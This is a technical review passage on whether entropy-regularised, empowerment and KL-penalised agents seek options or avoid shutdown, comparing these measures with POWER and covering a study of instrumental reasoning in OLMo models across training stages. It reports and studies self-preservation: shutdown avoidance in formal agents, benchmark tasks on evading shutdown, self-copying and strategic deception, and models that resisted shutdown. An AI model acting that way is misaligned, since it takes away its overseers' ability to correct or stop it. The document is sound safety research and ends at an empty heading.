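This is the soft Bellman equation with α as the temperature and the reward replaced by β times the entropy of each action's outcome. Only the ratio of β to α affects behaviour. At β = 0, the equation describes an entropy-regularised agent without rewards. When α and β are equal, a coin toss in the environment is worth as much as a free choice between two outcomes, whereas a coin toss that the agent cannot influence adds nothing to empowerment.

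The agent avoids absorbing states because Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues give it only one action there, "stay". Death therefore has zero value, like a shutdown that ends the entropy bonus. If the agent kept all its actions after death, an agent with β = 0 would be indifferent to dying.

In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) questions the assumption that death has zero entropy. Physically, a dying organism loses the boundary between itself and its surroundings, and entropy rises. Kiefer concludes that death should attract an occupancy-maximising agent unless the model already separates the agent from its environment.

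The strength of the objection depends on β. If a dead agent's body drifts at random among k states, it earns β log k per step. With α = β, death is then worth more than a life with four free moves when k exceeds four. At β = 0 the drift earns nothing, and the agent avoids death only because the modeller has given dead agents no choices.

### What occupancy agents did in simulation

In their first experiment, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues placed agents in a grid of four rooms, each with food in one corner. Each agent had nine actions, including standing still, and lost a unit of energy at every step. In the main comparison, a meal restored 10 units, the reserve held up to 100 and each episode could last 50,000 steps. The occupancy agent had β = 0. The comparison agent maximised discounted food but took occasional random actions, at a rate that made it survive as long as the occupancy agent.

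The occupancy agent entered all four rooms, and it visited every location at the food values tested, except when meals were small. The food-maximising agent spent most of its time near one food source, and an agent that moved at random starved early. When the occupancy agent was short of energy, it went to the food with almost no variation in its actions. An agent whose only goal is randomness can therefore behave predictably if doing so leaves it free to vary its actions later.

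In a second version, one room moved the agent at random, whatever action the agent chose. Agents with a larger β spent more time in this room, and more far-sighted agents spent less, because they could not reliably get food from there.

Three other experiments compared the occupancy agent with one that earned 1 for every step alive:

- **Cat and mouse.** A mouse had to get past a cat to reach food, and could lure it away by running around an obstacle. The occupancy agent ran clockwise about half the time, while the survival agent did so in up to 90% of cases.
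- **Pole on a cart.** An episode ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart hit a border. The survival agent kept the pole nearly upright, and the occupancy agent swung it widely from side to side.
- **Four-legged robot.** Here a neural network had to learn the policy, using soft actor-critic with all rewards set to zero. The occupancy agent learned to walk, jump and spin, and travelled much further than the survival agent.

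In another test, the agent could open a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. It left the fence open about half the time at β = 0, but almost always at α = β, because the pet's random movements then counted towards the agent's own total. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, but the agent would value any other source of random movement in the same way.

These results show that a single objective can lead an agent both to avoid death and to vary its behaviour. They are weaker evidence that this objective is better than reward, because the tests mostly measure variety, which the occupancy agent maximises and the survival agent has no reason to pursue.

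A similar caution applies to the comparison with empowerment, because the empowerment agents moved greedily to the most empowered state available. An agent that maximises any fixed score of states in this way, including POWER, will be predictable unless there are ties. In the four rooms, an agent that maximised 5-step empowerment went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. On the cart, a 3-step version kept the pole close to upright. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues conclude from these results that empowerment produces little variety. Agents that greedily maximise empowerment or POWER keep many states within reach without visiting them.

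### Empowerment with a temperature

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, combine empowerment with reward. They give each a separate weight. With the weight on reward set to 1 and the weight on empowerment written as τ, the agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[R(s_t,a_t)+\tau\log\frac{p(a_t\mid s_t,s_{t+1})}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}\right].$$

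Here p is the probability that an observer would assign to the action taken, given the policy and the move from one state to the next. If the move identifies the action, p is 1 and the bonus is −τ log π, the ordinary entropy bonus. If the move gives no information about the action, p equals π and the bonus is zero. On average, the bonus is τ times the mutual information between the action and the next state.

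The values satisfy a version of the soft Bellman equation with an extra term for p:

$$V(s)=\tau\log\sum_a\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[\tau\log p(a\mid s,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]}{\tau}\Big).$$

The best policy is difficult to find because it depends on p, which itself depends on the policy. Leibfried and colleagues prove that the optimal values are nevertheless unique, and compute them with two nested loops. The inner loop alternates between updating p and updating the policy, as in the standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm for channel capacity, and the outer loop updates the values.

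The weight τ acts as a temperature, and at zero the agent maximises reward alone. In the undiscounted fork with utilities of 5 on the left and 10 and 0 on the right, the agent goes right 69% of the time at τ = 10, however many copies of the "left" action it has. With ten copies, the ordinary entropy-regularised agent went right only 18% of the time. A final state where every action loops also earns no bonus.

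Without rewards, the agent accumulates one-step empowerment, so a discount factor replaces the fixed horizon. In a grid world, Leibfried and colleagues found that these values were high where the agent could reach many other states and low near corners and dead ends, even though each term covers only one step.

Leibfried and colleagues also tested two learning algorithms on simulated robots, with ten runs per task. One used the objective above. The other learned empowerment values separately and added them to the reward for soft actor-critic. Both learned faster at first on three pendulum tasks, and each improved performance on some of the harder robots. But the first was not consistently better than plain soft actor-critic, and the added empowerment reward did not always help the second. They explain that some tasks give high rewards in states with low empowerment, so the two signals conflict.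 The experiments measured task performance and did not test whether the agents preferred open states.

### Variety and control

Kiefer treats empowerment and path occupancy as two forms of entropy maximisation under constraints. Empowerment measures the variety in the states reached minus the part the agent's actions do not explain, so its constraint is control. Path occupancy has no explicit constraint, but Kiefer argues it has an implicit one, because the model assumes an agent that continues to exist and has actions to choose from.

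Kiefer also relates empowerment to causal entropic forces, which Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed in 2013 as a model of intelligent behaviour. These forces push a system towards states that allow a greater variety of future paths. A generalised form of empowerment in which the agent acts only at the first step gives a version of this model.

A negative β brings the occupancy objective close to empowerment, because the agent then values varied actions with predictable results. The two still differ when several actions have the same result. For example, an agent in a dead end with five useless buttons receives α log 5 per step by choosing uniformly among them, but its empowerment is zero. The value of β doesn't matter here because the result of each action is certain.

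The table compares the measures at a final state, where every action leads back to that state. Every measure except POWER is computed with no reward, while POWER averages over possible rewards.

| Measure | What it counts | How it treats time | Value of a dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | the best reward obtainable, averaged over reward functions | discount factor | 1/2 under uniform rewards, against 2/3 for a choice of two final states |
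| Empowerment | distinct states that the agent can reliably reach | only the state after exactly n steps | 0 |
| Trajectory empowerment | distinct paths that the agent can reliably produce | all steps up to n, equally | 0 |
| Plain action entropy | action labels | discount factor | the same as an open region with equally many actions |
| Path occupancy | available actions and, if β is positive, random transitions | discount factor | 0 if "stay" is the only action |
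| The bonus of Leibfried and colleagues | how well each next state reveals the action taken | discount factor | 0 |

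## Experiments with entropy-regularised agents

Researchers have tested entropy-regularised agents on cliffs, pendulums, drones and walking robots. In some tests the agents avoid states where few actions are safe, and in others they drift into states where no action helps. An entropy bonus can produce both results because it rewards an agent for being in states where it can vary its actions without losing much reward. The tests mostly measure safety or task reward, and none appears to measure POWER.

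### A fenced cliff

Massiani and colleagues begin with a small grid world based on the cliff-walking task. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, three cells in the middle of the bottom row form the cliff, and the right-hand column is the target. The agent can move in four directions and receives a reward of −1 for every action until it reaches the target. In the fenced version, it cannot choose an action that leads over the edge, so a cell beside the cliff has three available actions instead of four. The policy's entropy there is at most log 3 (1.10), compared with log 4 (1.39) elsewhere.

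The best policy was computed at several temperatures. As the temperature rises, the most likely path under that policy moves away from the cliff and takes longer to reach the target. The fence already makes a fall impossible, so the agent gives up reward on this detour only to keep a fourth action available.

Massiani and colleagues also computed the policy of an agent that maximises entropy alone. If the agent starts on the right, it heads for the target, where all four actions leave it in place and it collects the full entropy bonus forever. If it starts on the left, its most likely path leads to the top left corner, because the route to the target passes through cells with fewer available actions. They describe this as a trade-off between short-term and long-term entropy that depends on γ.

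Suppose, as a simplification, that crossing to the target takes three steps, each with an entropy of log 3, and that the agent then collects log 4 per step. Staying on the left yields log 4 − 0.03 per step. Crossing gives the higher discounted total only if γ is above about 0.96. Massiani and colleagues did not test this dependence on γ. They used γ = 0.95 for the cliff and 0.99 for their other experiments.

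Without the fence, the agent can enter the cliff, where it incurs a penalty once and then stays forever with four actions and the full entropy bonus. At a high enough temperature, this bonus outweighs any fixed penalty, so the agent becomes less safe. Raising the temperature makes it more cautious only if the penalty rises too.

### Total entropy rises with temperature

Massiani and colleagues prove two results about temperature in finite, deterministic environments where the agent may use only safe policies. The first is that the policy approaches that of the pure-entropy agent as the temperature τ grows without limit. This happens because, when the soft Bellman equation is divided by τ, the reward term becomes R/τ and shrinks to zero, leaving only the entropy terms.

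The second result is that the agent's total discounted entropy never falls as the temperature rises. Take two temperatures, τ₁ < τ₂, and write G₁ and G₂ for the expected discounted rewards of the best policies, and S₁ and S₂ for their total entropies. Each policy is the best one at its own temperature, so

$$G_1+\tau_1S_1\ge G_2+\tau_1S_2 \quad\text{and}\quad G_2+\tau_2S_2\ge G_1+\tau_2S_1.$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the rewards and leaves (τ₂ − τ₁)(S₂ − S₁) ≥ 0, so S₂ is at least S₁. The first inequality then implies that G₂ is at most G₁, so reward never increases when entropy does.

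Massiani and colleagues use total entropy as a measure of robustness, since an agent can have high entropy over time only if it keeps many safe actions available. Their proof concerns only the total, so it does not show that the agent keeps further from a cliff at every step or withstands more noise. They support the link between entropy and robustness with experiments and leave a precise account of it to future work.

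### Pendulum and hopper

The first of these experiments uses a pendulum that starts upright. Reward is highest when the pendulum leans 40 degrees to one side, but the agent's motor is too weak to hold it there. An episode ends with a penalty if the pendulum tilts by 90 degrees. All the trained agents leaned the pendulum towards the 40-degree target, and those trained at higher temperatures settled it closer to upright.

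The second experiment uses the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. For each temperature, Massiani and colleagues trained 25 agents without noise, then tested each for 100 episodes at each noise level. In the tests, the agent always took its most likely action, and the experimenters added a random disturbance to that action. The table gives the average share of episodes without a failure. A noise level of 0.8 means a disturbance between −0.8 and 0.8, on controls that run from −2 to 2 for the pendulum and from −1 to 1 for the hopper.

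| Training temperature | Pendulum, noise 0.8 | Pendulum, noise 1.6 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 0% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 100% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 89% | 83% |

Agents trained at higher temperatures generally withstood more noise, although the success rate fell at the highest temperature. The hopper's results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at τ = 1 and a noise of 0.5.

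Safer agents earned less reward. At high temperatures, some hoppers learned to move forward slowly, while others stood still and collected only the reward for staying upright. Massiani and colleagues remark that standing still may be the most robust behaviour, but an agent that does this has not done its task.

Unlike on the fenced cliff, failure ended the episode, so the agent received no further entropy bonus. The success rates therefore reflect both the shortage of safe actions near the edge and the loss of the bonus after a failure.

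### Robustness from varied behaviour

An entropy bonus can also make an agent robust by giving it several ways to do the same task. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that maximising reward plus entropy is equivalent to maximising the worst-case reward over a set of similar reward functions. An imagined adversary picks the reward function from this set after seeing the policy.

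In a one-step example with τ = 1, an agent chooses between two actions with rewards 2 and 1. The adversary may replace the rewards r with new rewards r′ as long as Σ exp(r − r′) is at most a fixed budget, here 2, so it can lower one reward if it raises the other enough. If the agent always takes the first action, the adversary can lower that action's reward to 1.31. If the agent uses softmax, it takes the first action 73% of the time, and the adversary minimises its expected reward by setting both rewards to 1.62. In general, a policy's worst-case expected reward equals its expected reward under r plus its entropy, minus the logarithm of the budget. The softmax policy maximises this quantity, so it has the best guarantee.

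Eysenbach and Levine prove a related result for changes in the environment's dynamics, but it requires training on a more pessimistic reward function. By their measure, the allowed changes are at least as large as the policy's total entropy. They treat discounting as part of the dynamics, as Levine does, and do not study its effect.

In one experiment, a simulated robot arm pushed a puck to a goal. An agent trained with an entropy bonus used many routes, while an agent trained without one always used the same route. When the experimenters placed an obstacle on that route, the agent without the bonus almost always hit it, while the agent with the bonus often got round it. In another test, they moved the hole in a peg-insertion task to the worst place they could find within a given distance. Both agents succeeded almost every time for small shifts, but only the entropy-regularised agent still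 succeeded at 1.5 and 2 centimetres. When they moved the puck partway through an episode, only the agent with the largest entropy coefficient coped with large displacements.

This robustness comes largely from the agent's randomness, since a varied policy will sometimes take a route that remains open. In the tests by Massiani and colleagues, the agents always took their most likely action, so any benefit had to come from where they went. Those results are better evidence than this robustness that an entropy bonus changes which states an agent prefers.

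### Agents that avoid finishing

Earlier work had shown that a preference for high-entropy states can interfere with a task. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) tested soft actor-critic on a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end and loses 0.05 reward per step until it reaches the right end, where the episode finishes. Its action is a number between −1 and 1, and only values in the top tenth of that range move it right.

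At a fixed temperature of 0.2, the agent hardly ever finished. On each step, acting at random earned it an entropy bonus of about 0.14, more than the 0.05 it lost, and the bonus stopped when it reached the right end. With an automatically adjusted temperature, the agent eventually learned to finish every time, but more slowly than agents without this incentive.

Yu and colleagues then made the right end an ordinary position, so that the bonus continued there. All the agents learned to go to it and stay. This fits the earlier calculation about bonuses that stop at termination, but this version also let the agent leave the right end and used an adjustable temperature, and either change could have affected the result. A closer test would change only whether the bonus continued, keeping the right end inescapable and the temperature fixed.

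A two-legged walking robot showed similar behaviour. Its task was to walk forward, and falling ended the episode. Partway through training, the robot did the splits and stayed there until the time limit, collecting the entropy bonus. It took a long time to unlearn this, even after the automatic adjustment had made the bonus very small.

Yu and colleagues proposed two remedies. SACZero subtracts a running average from the bonus, so that surviving no longer earns a bonus on average. SACLite still rewards randomness in the current action but leaves future entropy out of the agent's values. It is therefore a learned version of noise-aware softmax, which values an action by the reward expected under the agent's own noisy policy. SACLite matched or outperformed soft actor-critic across a wide range of robot tasks, and it did much better on two robot-arm tasks even though the episodes had no terminal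 states.

SACLite also did well in a robustness test modelled on one by Eysenbach and Levine, in which an obstacle appeared only after training. Its average return was 9.68, compared with 9.46 for soft actor-critic. At least in this task, the agent did not need to value future entropy to be robust.

Later results are mixed. Yu and colleagues had suspected that part of the problem was a constantly changing temperature, which keeps shifting the values the agent has to learn. Zhan and colleagues address this by learning reward and entropy values separately and combining them only when they update the policy. On a simulated humanoid, their agent reached an average return of 12,542, compared with 10,829 for the algorithm they built on. The agent still valued future entropy, so removing entropy from the agent's values is not the only remedy. But Zhan and colleagues also changed the entropy target,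 so the comparison does not show how much the separation helped.

### When few actions are correct

Tasks that require precision can mislead an entropy-regularised agent even if every episode has the same length. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example with actions between −1 and 1. From the start state, actions in the lower half of the range lead to a good state and those in the upper half lead to a bad one. At the good state, actions in the middle tenth of the range earn 1 and all others lose 20. At the bad state, every action loses 1.

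An optimal agent goes to the good state and earns 1. But at τ = 1 and γ = 0.99, going to the good state has a soft value of −0.603 and going to the bad state has a soft value of −0.304, because the agent has to act precisely at the good state but can act at random at the bad state without doing any worse. The best policy for this objective would go to the bad state 57% of the time. The soft actor-critic agent that Zhang and colleagues trained went there almost always, because its policy was a single bell curve that settled on the half of the action range that leads to the bad state.

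The agent prefers the good state when the temperature τ is below 0.87. At τ = 1, it would also prefer the good state if the penalty for the bad state were greater than 1.30. Discounting does not change the preference here because it multiplies both soft values by the same factor.

This explains why the bonus can push an agent away from a cliff and towards a bad state. Near the cliff, a fence or a heavy penalty leaves few usable actions. In the bad state, the loss is small and the same for every action, so all are usable. The good state has more POWER because it leads to two final states, while the bad state leads to one. Under independent uniform rewards, their POWER is 2/3 and 1/2 respectively.

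Zhang and colleagues prove that such traps can be built into any decision process with continuous actions. They insert an extra state before each possible next state. Some actions at the extra state lead to that next state, and the rest lead to a new final state. By choosing the rewards and the share of actions that continue, they can make the entropy-regularised agent follow any policy they like, even the worst one, without changing the ordinary optimal policy. The proof does not show how common such traps are.

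They also compared soft actor-critic, at a fixed temperature of 0.2, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which they ran without an entropy term. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle, flying a drone and controlling a four-legged robot. Soft actor-critic could fly the drone with simplified dynamics but not with realistic ones. The two algorithms differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone does not show that entropy caused the difference in performance.

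Zhang and colleagues found more direct evidence by training a second set of value estimates on the same data without the entropy bonus. When the vehicle was about to leave its track, the ordinary soft values favoured an action that took it further away, while the values without entropy favoured braking and steering back. An agent corrected most of the mistakes on the vehicle and the drone by switching to the second set whenever the two strongly disagreed.

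The same bias helped on three other tasks. In one, a wall stood between the agent and its goal. Moving closer to the goal earned immediate reward, and PPO got stuck in front of the wall, but soft actor-critic found a way round it.

### Viable actions are different from POWER

None of these experiments measures POWER, and the fenced cliff shows why the number of safe actions is a poor substitute. Moving one cell away from the fence can raise the highest possible entropy by 0.29 per step. But neighbouring cells can reach each other in one step, so by the bound that Turner and colleagues proved, their POWER differs by at most 0.05 at γ = 0.95 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

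The pure-entropy agent that starts on the right even gives up POWER by entering a target cell. With uniform rewards, a target cell has a POWER of 1/2, since the agent can never leave it. A cell beside the target column has a POWER of at least 0.66, because the agent can still choose between at least two target cells. An agent that sought POWER would not enter the target, but the entropy-maximising agent enters because it can press four buttons there.

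Total entropy and POWER also treat bad options differently. Massiani and colleagues considered scoring a policy by the number of safe actions in each state it visits, but rejected this because it rewards actions that lead to states with few safe actions. Their total-entropy measure depends on where the agent's own random choices lead. POWER assumes optimal choices, so an extra action with bad consequences never lowers it.

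Some other studies come closer to the question:

- *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) works through a tree in which three actions lead to two, one and one final states. At very high temperature, its policy takes the first action half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. This is a calculation without discounting, and it does not average over reward functions.
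- Leibfried and colleagues used γ = 0.95 in one grid world and 0.6 in another, but the rewards differed as well, so the results do not isolate the effect of γ.
- *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards variety in the agent's position and direction, and one of its tests moves the goal to a random cell. POWER also averages over goals, but it assumes that the agent knows each goal and plans for it.
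- The occupancy agents of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues differed in how far-sighted they were, but they had no external reward for a temperature to weigh against entropy.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates an argument by Krakovna and Kramar that many of the reward functions an agent might learn in training would lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The argument swaps rewards between states, much like the proofs about optimal agents, and requires γ to be close to 1. It also assumes that the agent maximises discounted reward, so it does not cover softmax agents either.

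### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to measure POWER or shutdown avoidance in softmax agents while varying both temperature and discounting. Such an experiment could start with small mazes like those in which Harris computed the POWER of optimal agents. Each maze would have a shutdown state and several other places to settle. The experimenter would draw many reward functions, include every permutation of some of them, and compute how each of the four softmax agents behaves at every combination of, say, five temperatures and five discount factors.

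For each combination, the experimenter would record:

- the chance that the agent ever shuts down;
- the share of each orbit in which it is more likely to take the branch with more options;
- the average chance of taking that branch;
- the agent's suboptimal POWER, which allows for its own mistakes.

Raising γ alone also makes choices between lasting rewards less random, so one set of runs would keep τ fixed and another would raise τ in proportion to γ/(1 − γ). The experimenter would also have to vary whether the entropy bonus continues after shutdown and how many actions the shutdown state has. Otherwise, a preference for staying on might reflect only how the bonus is applied when an episode ends.

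In the earlier example of the two connected rooms, patience pushed the entropy-regularised agent towards the rooms and the noise-aware agent away from them. Soft actor-critic and SACLite are learned versions of these two agents, respectively, so researchers could train both at fixed temperatures to test whether patience has the same effects in larger environments.

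## Temperature, discounting and options in trained language models

The simulated agents in those experiments learned to act from scratch, whereas a language model starts reinforcement learning with behavior learned from text. A KL penalty often keeps the model close to this starting point, called the reference policy. The best policy under this penalty is a softmax over outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability under the reference policy. Because these weights are unequal, the symmetry behind the counting theorems fails.

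### Reference probabilities in place of counts

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. In reinforcement learning, it writes a response y to a prompt, the response receives a reward r(y), and training makes responses with higher rewards more likely. With a KL penalty of strength β, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

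Here β corresponds to the temperature τ, not to 1/τ. The algebra used earlier for the entropy bonus gives the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big).$$

After training, the odds of one behaviour over another are their odds under the reference policy multiplied by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in reward. Suppose the reference policy shows a behaviour once for every 10,000 times it does something else, and the behaviour earns 1 more unit of reward. At β = 0.1, the odds become 2.2 to 1, so the model shows the behaviour 69% of the time. At β = 0.2, they are 0.015 to 1, or 1.5% of the time. The odds are even at β = 1/ln 10,000, about 0.109.

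In the fork, suppose the reference policy ends in A 98% of the time and in B and C 1% of the time each. This has the same effect as lowering the utilities of B and C by 4.6β relative to A. Over the six orders of the utilities 10, 5 and 0, the trained model treats the open branch as follows:

| β | Orders in which right is more likely | Average chance of going right |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 4 of 6 | 0.667 |
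| 1 | 4 of 6 | 0.533 |
| 2 | 2 of 6 | 0.244 |
| 5 | none | 0.043 |
| very high | none | 0.020 |

Ordinary softmax over outcomes is the special case in which the reference policy reaches all three outcomes equally often. Softmax's average chance of going right was 2/3 at every temperature, and at high temperatures it favoured the open branch in all six orders. Here, a strong penalty makes the policy favour the closed branch in all six orders, because the reference policy favours that branch.

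The swap argument fails because exchanging the rewards of A and B does not exchange their reference probabilities, so B does not end up with the probability A had. The reference probabilities come from earlier training, and changing the reward does not change them. The number of outcomes still matters indirectly, because the weight of a behaviour is the total reference probability of all the responses that show it. Additional wordings increase that weight only if the reference policy would use them.

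### Rewards that only check the answer

Much recent training uses verifiable rewards, which a program assigns by checking the answer. For mathematics and code, the reward is usually 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*). All correct responses then have the same reward, so the best penalised policy leaves their odds relative to one another unchanged.

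This limits how much training can favour an unwanted behaviour that happens to help. Suppose that, on some prompt, responses that show the behaviour are always correct and other responses are correct half the time. Training can then at most double the behaviour's odds, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, however weak the penalty. If other responses are correct 1% of the time, training can raise the odds at most a hundredfold. The full factor of exp(1/β) applies only when other responses always fail, which was an implicit assumption in the example with odds of 2.2 to 1. Training therefore boosts a rare behaviour most on problems that the model rarely solves any other way.

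These limits hold for the exact optimum on a single prompt. A network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so behaviour that is rewarded on hard problems may spread to easy ones. Training may also never sample a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 responses, in which case the behaviour cannot be rewarded.

Some training has no KL penalty. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. Its objective, as Li and colleagues write it, contains only a limit on how far each update can move the model. Every policy that always answers correctly is then optimal, and the one the model learns depends on its starting point and the course of training.

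Text generation without outside tools is a deterministic tree, because each token leads to exactly one longer text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that uses this structure to derive an optimal policy from the values of a policy that writes at random, when the only reward is 1 or 0 at the end. A token has a positive value under random writing exactly when some correct answer remains reachable after it, so always choosing such tokens leads to a correct answer. An optimal policy for such a task therefore has to keep a correct ending reachable, but keeping additional endings open does not increase its reward.

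### Penalty strength, entropy bonus and sampling temperature

The penalty strength β is easy to confuse with two other settings that affect a language model's randomness. One is the weight on an entropy bonus during training. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines a language model's entropy as the entropy of its next-token choices, averaged over all positions in a response and all prompts in a dataset. A bonus on this quantity mainly rewards varied wording. If a model can agree to stop in eight equally likely phrasings, these act as duplicated actions and contribute log 8 = 2.08 nats. A single choice between stopping and continuing contributes at most log 2 = 0.69 nats, even if everything afterwards depends on it.

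The effect of an entropy bonus also depends on whether the developer sums or averages entropy across tokens. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens with an average entropy of 0.1, and the weight on the bonus is 0.01. A summed bonus is worth 1, as much as a correct answer, and it grows with the length of the response. An averaged bonus is worth 0.001 and gives no direct incentive to keep writing.

The other setting is the sampling temperature T, which a user can change after training. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, without using the reward. If one token is 10,000 times less likely than another at T = 1, it becomes 100 times less likely at T = 2 and 100 million times less likely at T = 0.5.

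Raising the sampling temperature T has a different effect from training at a higher temperature, because the model's earlier choices still reflect the values it learned in training. In the original fork, the entropy-regularised agent trained at τ = 10 goes right 69% of the time. Doubling its sampling temperature takes the square root of the odds of going right at the start, which lowers the chance to 60%. An agent trained at τ = 20 would go right 67% of the time. The chance falls to 1/2 at very high sampling temperatures, but to 2/3 at very high training temperatures. A tester who varies only T therefore learns little about how the training temperature affects a preference for open options.

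### One reward for the whole response

Li and colleagues' objective has no discount factor. The reward comes at the end, and every token in a response receives the same credit for it, which amounts to γ = 1 within the response. If the objective discounted rewards by the token, a reward 1,000 tokens away would count for about 1/23,000 of its value with γ = 0.99, and 37% with γ = 0.999.

An episode in this set-up is one response, so its length varies from problem to problem. Training in effect applies no discounting within the response, and nothing that happens afterwards affects the reward. The theorem about average-optimal agents, by contrast, assumes an unlimited future.

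The effect of a shutdown on reward therefore depends on when it happens. A shutdown after the response does not reduce the model's reward in training, but an interruption halfway through can eliminate all of that reward. A longer task with many tool calls extends the time during which staying on is useful. It also adds outcomes that the model does not control, so the simple formula for a deterministic tree may no longer hold.

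### Entropy loss during training

Without countermeasures, reinforcement learning tends to make a reasoning model less random. Li and colleagues report that entropy under GRPO often falls throughout training and that responses become more alike. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that one search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 training steps. If those figures are in nats, this is equivalent to a drop from 1.21 to 1.07 equally likely tokens at each position.

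*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the loss of entropy mainly to tokens with a positive advantage, meaning those in responses that did better than expected. Training raises the probability of these tokens, which concentrates the model's choices when it already prefers them. For example, moving a two-way choice from 90:10 to 95:5 lowers its entropy from 0.33 to 0.20. The paper also finds that entropy is affected by the limit on the size of updates, the reuse of responses from earlier versions of the model, and the diversity of the training data. Models that lose more entropy are worse calibrated, so their confidence matches their accuracy less well.

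Developers have tried several remedies for entropy collapse. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies a KL penalty to low-entropy tokens, with a stronger constraint where collapse is most likely. Li and colleagues instead change the distribution that the training objective refers to. In one comparison, entropy remained stable when they sampled responses at the ordinary temperature but reweighted them as if they came from a higher one. Entropy collapsed when they sampled at the higher temperature and reweighted the responses back to the ordinary one. Their method improved on GRPO by about 20% on average across seven reasoning benchmarks. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes an opposite failure, in which entropy grows so large that noise obscures the learning signal.

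Falling entropy resembles a falling temperature, but average entropy over tokens does not show which choices have become more predictable. A model's phrasing might become less varied while its decisions about shutdown stay as unpredictable as before. Training prompts about mathematics may not involve such decisions.

### Instrumental reasoning across training stages

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) measured how often a model expresses instrumental reasoning at different stages of training. It used InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark with 76 tasks in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deceiving. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and responses that scored at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

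The experiments used 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. The earliest had been through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses. The next had also been through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses, and the rest came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

| Training stage | Instrumental responses | 95% confidence interval |
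|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| DPO | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe a rise early in reinforcement learning and a later decline, but the decline is much better supported. Most of the rise had already occurred by the end of DPO, and the peak at step 200 is a single checkpoint between others at 34.2% and 38.2%. Agreement with a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was also lowest at the peak (55%, compared with 88% for the final model).

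Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental responses and 3 started to. In a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, the rate of instrumental responses fell from 35.5% to 22.4%. The reported p-values range from 0.009 to 0.03 for the smaller model and are 0.034 and 0.029 for the larger one. But the tests in the main text are one-sided, checking only for a fall. Two-sided tests would roughly double these values, putting both of the larger model's p-values above the usual 5% threshold.

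The prompts may influence the rate. In one, a model that is organising a climate conference must say how it would deal with sceptics, including through steps that people might not immediately notice. Alparslan and colleagues labelled 41 of the 76 prompts as harmful in tone, and found that tone and two other features of the framing explained about 15% of the variation in scores. Removing a linear effect of tone left the decline unchanged. Response length may also influence the rate, because they cut off every response at 1,024 tokens. If later versions reason for longer before proposing a plan, the cut-off may exclude some of their plans.

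The study varies the training stage, but not the sampling temperature, the strength of a KL penalty or the length of the task. All responses used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and is equivalent to sampling at a temperature near zero. The measured rate is therefore roughly the share of prompts on which the instrumental option was the most likely response, rather than the average probability of choosing it. If a response depends on one token, a drop in the probability of the instrumental option from 51% to 49% means the model goes from always choosing it to never choosing it. Sampling each prompt many times would show whether the average probability fell as sharply as the measured rate.

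Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct answers may narrow a model's behaviour without giving it much reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. They also mention constraints that keep a model near a reference policy. Their data fit this account, but testing it would require repeating the training at several penalty strengths. They add that a model may give fewer instrumental responses because it is less likely to express such reasoning, even if what it has learned has not changed.

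Evidence on shutdown is similarly hard to generalise. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* recounts that some leading models resisted shutdown during a simple task, but that clearer instructions greatly reduced their resistance.

### Whether the theorems apply to trained models

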